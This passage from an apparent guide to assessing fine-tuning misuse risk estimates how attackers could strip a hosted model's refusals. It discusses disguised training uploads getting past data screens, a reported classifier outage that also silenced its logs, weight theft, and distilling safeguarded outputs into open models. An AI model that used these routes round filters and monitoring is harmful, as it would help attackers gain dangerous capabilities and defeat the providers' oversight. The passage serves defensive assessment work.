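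The provider can measure the combined rate by having testers run each attack from the upload through to the harmful answers. Suppose 3 of 20 attacks succeed, or 15%. The group has six attempts, so its chance of at least one success is about 62% if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.85⁶). The group's chance stays at 15% if it uses the same disguise every time and a disguise either always works or never does.

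Also, with only twenty tests, the true success rate could be as high as 34% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), in which case at least one of six independent attempts would succeed about 92% of the time. An assessor should therefore assume that this group can remove the model's refusals, even though each check stops 80% of attacks on its own. The limit of 20,000 examples still justifies a much smaller budget for capability training, because the limit applies even to attacks that the checks miss.

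A single fault can also disable several checks. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from contractors who give feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access then, according to ai.rud.is. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the log of what they would have flagged, so no reviewer saw any warnings. Anthropic later ran another classifier over the conversations it had kept. Apart from deliberate safety tests, the classifier flagged 62, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

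A single setting in a fine-tuning service could exempt a customer from both the data screen and the monitoring. Assessors should therefore ask which settings, software and staff the checks share. The provider can also submit known harmful files through each type of account every week to confirm that the alarms still work. If one fault could turn off two checks without anyone noticing, assessors should give the provider credit for only one of them.

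### Stolen weights

An attacker who steals the weights avoids every restriction on the service, so the budget for capability training returns to the starting figure of $1 million in all three cases. METR quotes the AI company Magic as saying that refusals, monitoring and similar safeguards generally work only while the company has secure possession of the weights. A reduced budget is therefore valid only for attackers whom the provider's security can stop from stealing the weights.

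Developers' policies differ in which attackers their security has to stop. According to METR's comparison, Microsoft aims to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and employees, as well as state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. But it excluded all sophisticated insiders, such as a bribed engineer with the right skills, whereas Anthropic had previously excluded only those working for a state.

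Current security appears to fall short of what would stop a capable state. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) cites a December 2026 Financial Times report that assessments had placed both companies at or below level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. That may be enough against criminals. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they would have to isolate their systems from outside networks and further restrict employees' access, which could slow their work. Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that no frontier developer, including itself, can stop states that use previously unknown software flaws, according to ai.rud.is. AI companies are also hiring from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence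 to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

The hypothetical group of five has no state behind it, so current security might be enough to keep it out, but small teams can now achieve more than they used to. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that three researchers from a small Indian firm broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of a Claude model. Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) notes that the attempt was part of a bug-hunting programme. Getting into a company's systems falls far short of copying its weights, which may have further protection. At Anthropic, for example, two people must approve access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data make large files slow to copy. Even so, an assessor should ask for recent results from penetration testers before assuming that five people can't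 steal a model.

Restrictions on a service can also make stealing the model's weights more attractive. Anthropic argues, according to ai.rud.is' summary of its report, that stricter identity checks and better defences against copying have this effect because they raise the cost of using a model without safeguards. The same should apply to restrictions on fine-tuning. This isn't a reason to drop them, since most attackers can't steal the weights, but a provider that tightens its service may also need to improve its security.

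Theft affects the safeguard estimate more than it affects the training budget. In the earlier example, a model could complete 60 of 100 dangerous tasks without refusals, or 70 after open-weight training, and the hosted service's safeguards cut the attacker's average to 6. If there is also a 2% chance that the attacker steals the weights and completes all 70, the average rises to about 7.3 tasks (0.98 × 6 + 0.02 × 70). Theft contributes 1.4 tasks to that average, including 1.2 from tasks the model could already do before further training.

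An average can hide how bad the rare outcome is, so the assessor should also report theft as a separate scenario, assuming the full open-weight budget and no protection from the service's safeguards.

### Other models the attacker could use

An attacker restricted on one model can still spend the rest of its budget on others. The group that can spend only $750 on the supervised service still has $999,250, which it could use to train an open-weight model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft therefore measures a model's risk against what attackers can already do with existing tools.

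For that comparison, the provider should give the open-weight model the full starting budget, because comparing its own retrained model with an open-weight model as downloaded would exaggerate the difference. The assessor should also compare the models task by task, because the difference between their totals can understate what the hosted model adds. Suppose the best open-weight model completes 55 of the 100 dangerous tasks after $1 million of training, and the hosted model completes 62 after everything its service allows. If only 50 of those tasks are the same, the hosted model adds 12 tasks rather than 7, and one of them might be the step that had been holding the group back.

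A capable open-weight model reduces the additional harm that a hosted model could cause, but it doesn't make the hosted service's restrictions stronger. The assessor should record this effect separately and keep the fine-tuning budget unchanged. Otherwise, a reader might take a small budget as evidence that the service has good checks.

The comparison can change quickly. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) cites researchers who say that China's adoption of open-weight models is closing its gap in AI capability with the United States. The ai.rud.is post gives the opinion, without test results, that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, is already as capable as Mythos 5. An assessor would have to test both models on the tasks in the threat profile.

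Attackers can also combine an open-weight model with a closed one. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training open models on a safeguarded model's answers recovered about 40% of a capability gap in chemistry. Copying a model through its answers takes a fraction of the time and cost of developing one, according to Anthropic, and the copy lacks the original's safeguards.

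Restrictions on fine-tuning don't stop an attacker from training another model on the closed model's answers, because collecting those answers only requires asking it questions. The $0 in the table is therefore correct for training the closed model itself, but the group could still spend its $1 million on training the other model. The relevant safeguard is monitoring for mass collection of answers, which the provider would have to test separately.

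### Mistakes that make the budget too small

The assessor can also double count within the table. In the supervised case, identity checks already limit the group to six attempts, so the difficulty of getting accounts shouldn't also lower the estimated chance of success per attempt.

A low rate of past misuse does not prove that the restrictions work. Suppose a provider has found no malicious jobs among 10,000. If its checks would have caught every one, an assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 jobs are malicious. If the checks catch only 10%, that limit rises to 30 in 10,000. Neither limit measures how much harm one successful attacker could do. Past customers may also have had less to gain from misuse if the model available then was weaker.

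In the hacking cases in Anthropic's threat report, the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. Good safeguards could explain this, and Anthropic says its safeguards greatly reduce what the stronger models will do for hackers. But attackers may also have had too little access to Mythos, or hidden their activity better. An assessor can't tell which explanation is right from the number of cases alone.

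Past misuse is still useful for checking earlier predictions. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests comparing previous risk assessments of similar models with what happened after release. If a provider predicted that attackers would need several months to replace an account but they did it in two days, the provider should revise that estimate for the next model as well.

Keeping the same budget after access widens is another mistake. Suppose the provider of the reinforcement service drops its approval requirement and customers can open accounts within days. The group's training time would rise from four months to six, and the amount it can spend on one model would rise from $292,000 to $438,000. If it can get three accounts, as on the supervised service, it would have six attempts instead of two. The provider may have left the model, the data screen and the price unchanged, in which case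 technical tests of them would not show that the budget is out of date.

### When to reopen the assessment

The assessor should record the events that would make each figure unreliable:

- **More access.** A company makes a newer model tunable, offers training on a model that was previously closed, or admits a new group of customers. The assessor has to redo the whole budget for that model.
- **A new training method.** Adding reinforcement fine-tuning, or letting customers write their own training loop, changes the entries for computing power, data and skill.
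- **A published attack.** Someone publishes a way past the current checks. The provider should run the attack on its own service and update the entries for skill and attempts.
- **A better way to use the same model.** Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one type of software flaw. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Nobody had retrained it. A change like this can make the capability estimate too low even if the fine-tuning budget is still correct.
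- **A security failure.** Stolen weights bring back the full open-weight budget immediately. A break-in that stops short of the weights is a reason to retest security against the assumed attacker.
- **A failed or weaker check.** The provider discovers an outage, exempts some customers or raises the threshold for flagging a job.
- **A stronger open-weight model.** The comparison with other routes needs new test results.

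Some of these events call for action within hours. FAR.AI's researchers removed GPT-4.1's refusals in less than an hour with a method they already knew, so a committee that meets quarterly would be far too slow after a published attack. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to consider whether they will hear about a weakness before the public does and how quickly they can fix it. For a fine-tuning service, the record should name someone who can pause new jobs the same day and list the tests the service must pass before it reopens.

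The assessment also needs an expiry date, because the provider may not notice every trigger. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). An expiry of three months would be the better choice for the invented group, which needs up to six months to get a working model. If a new method makes the attack feasible just after one assessment, the next would fall about halfway through a six-month project, while the provider could still close the group's accounts.
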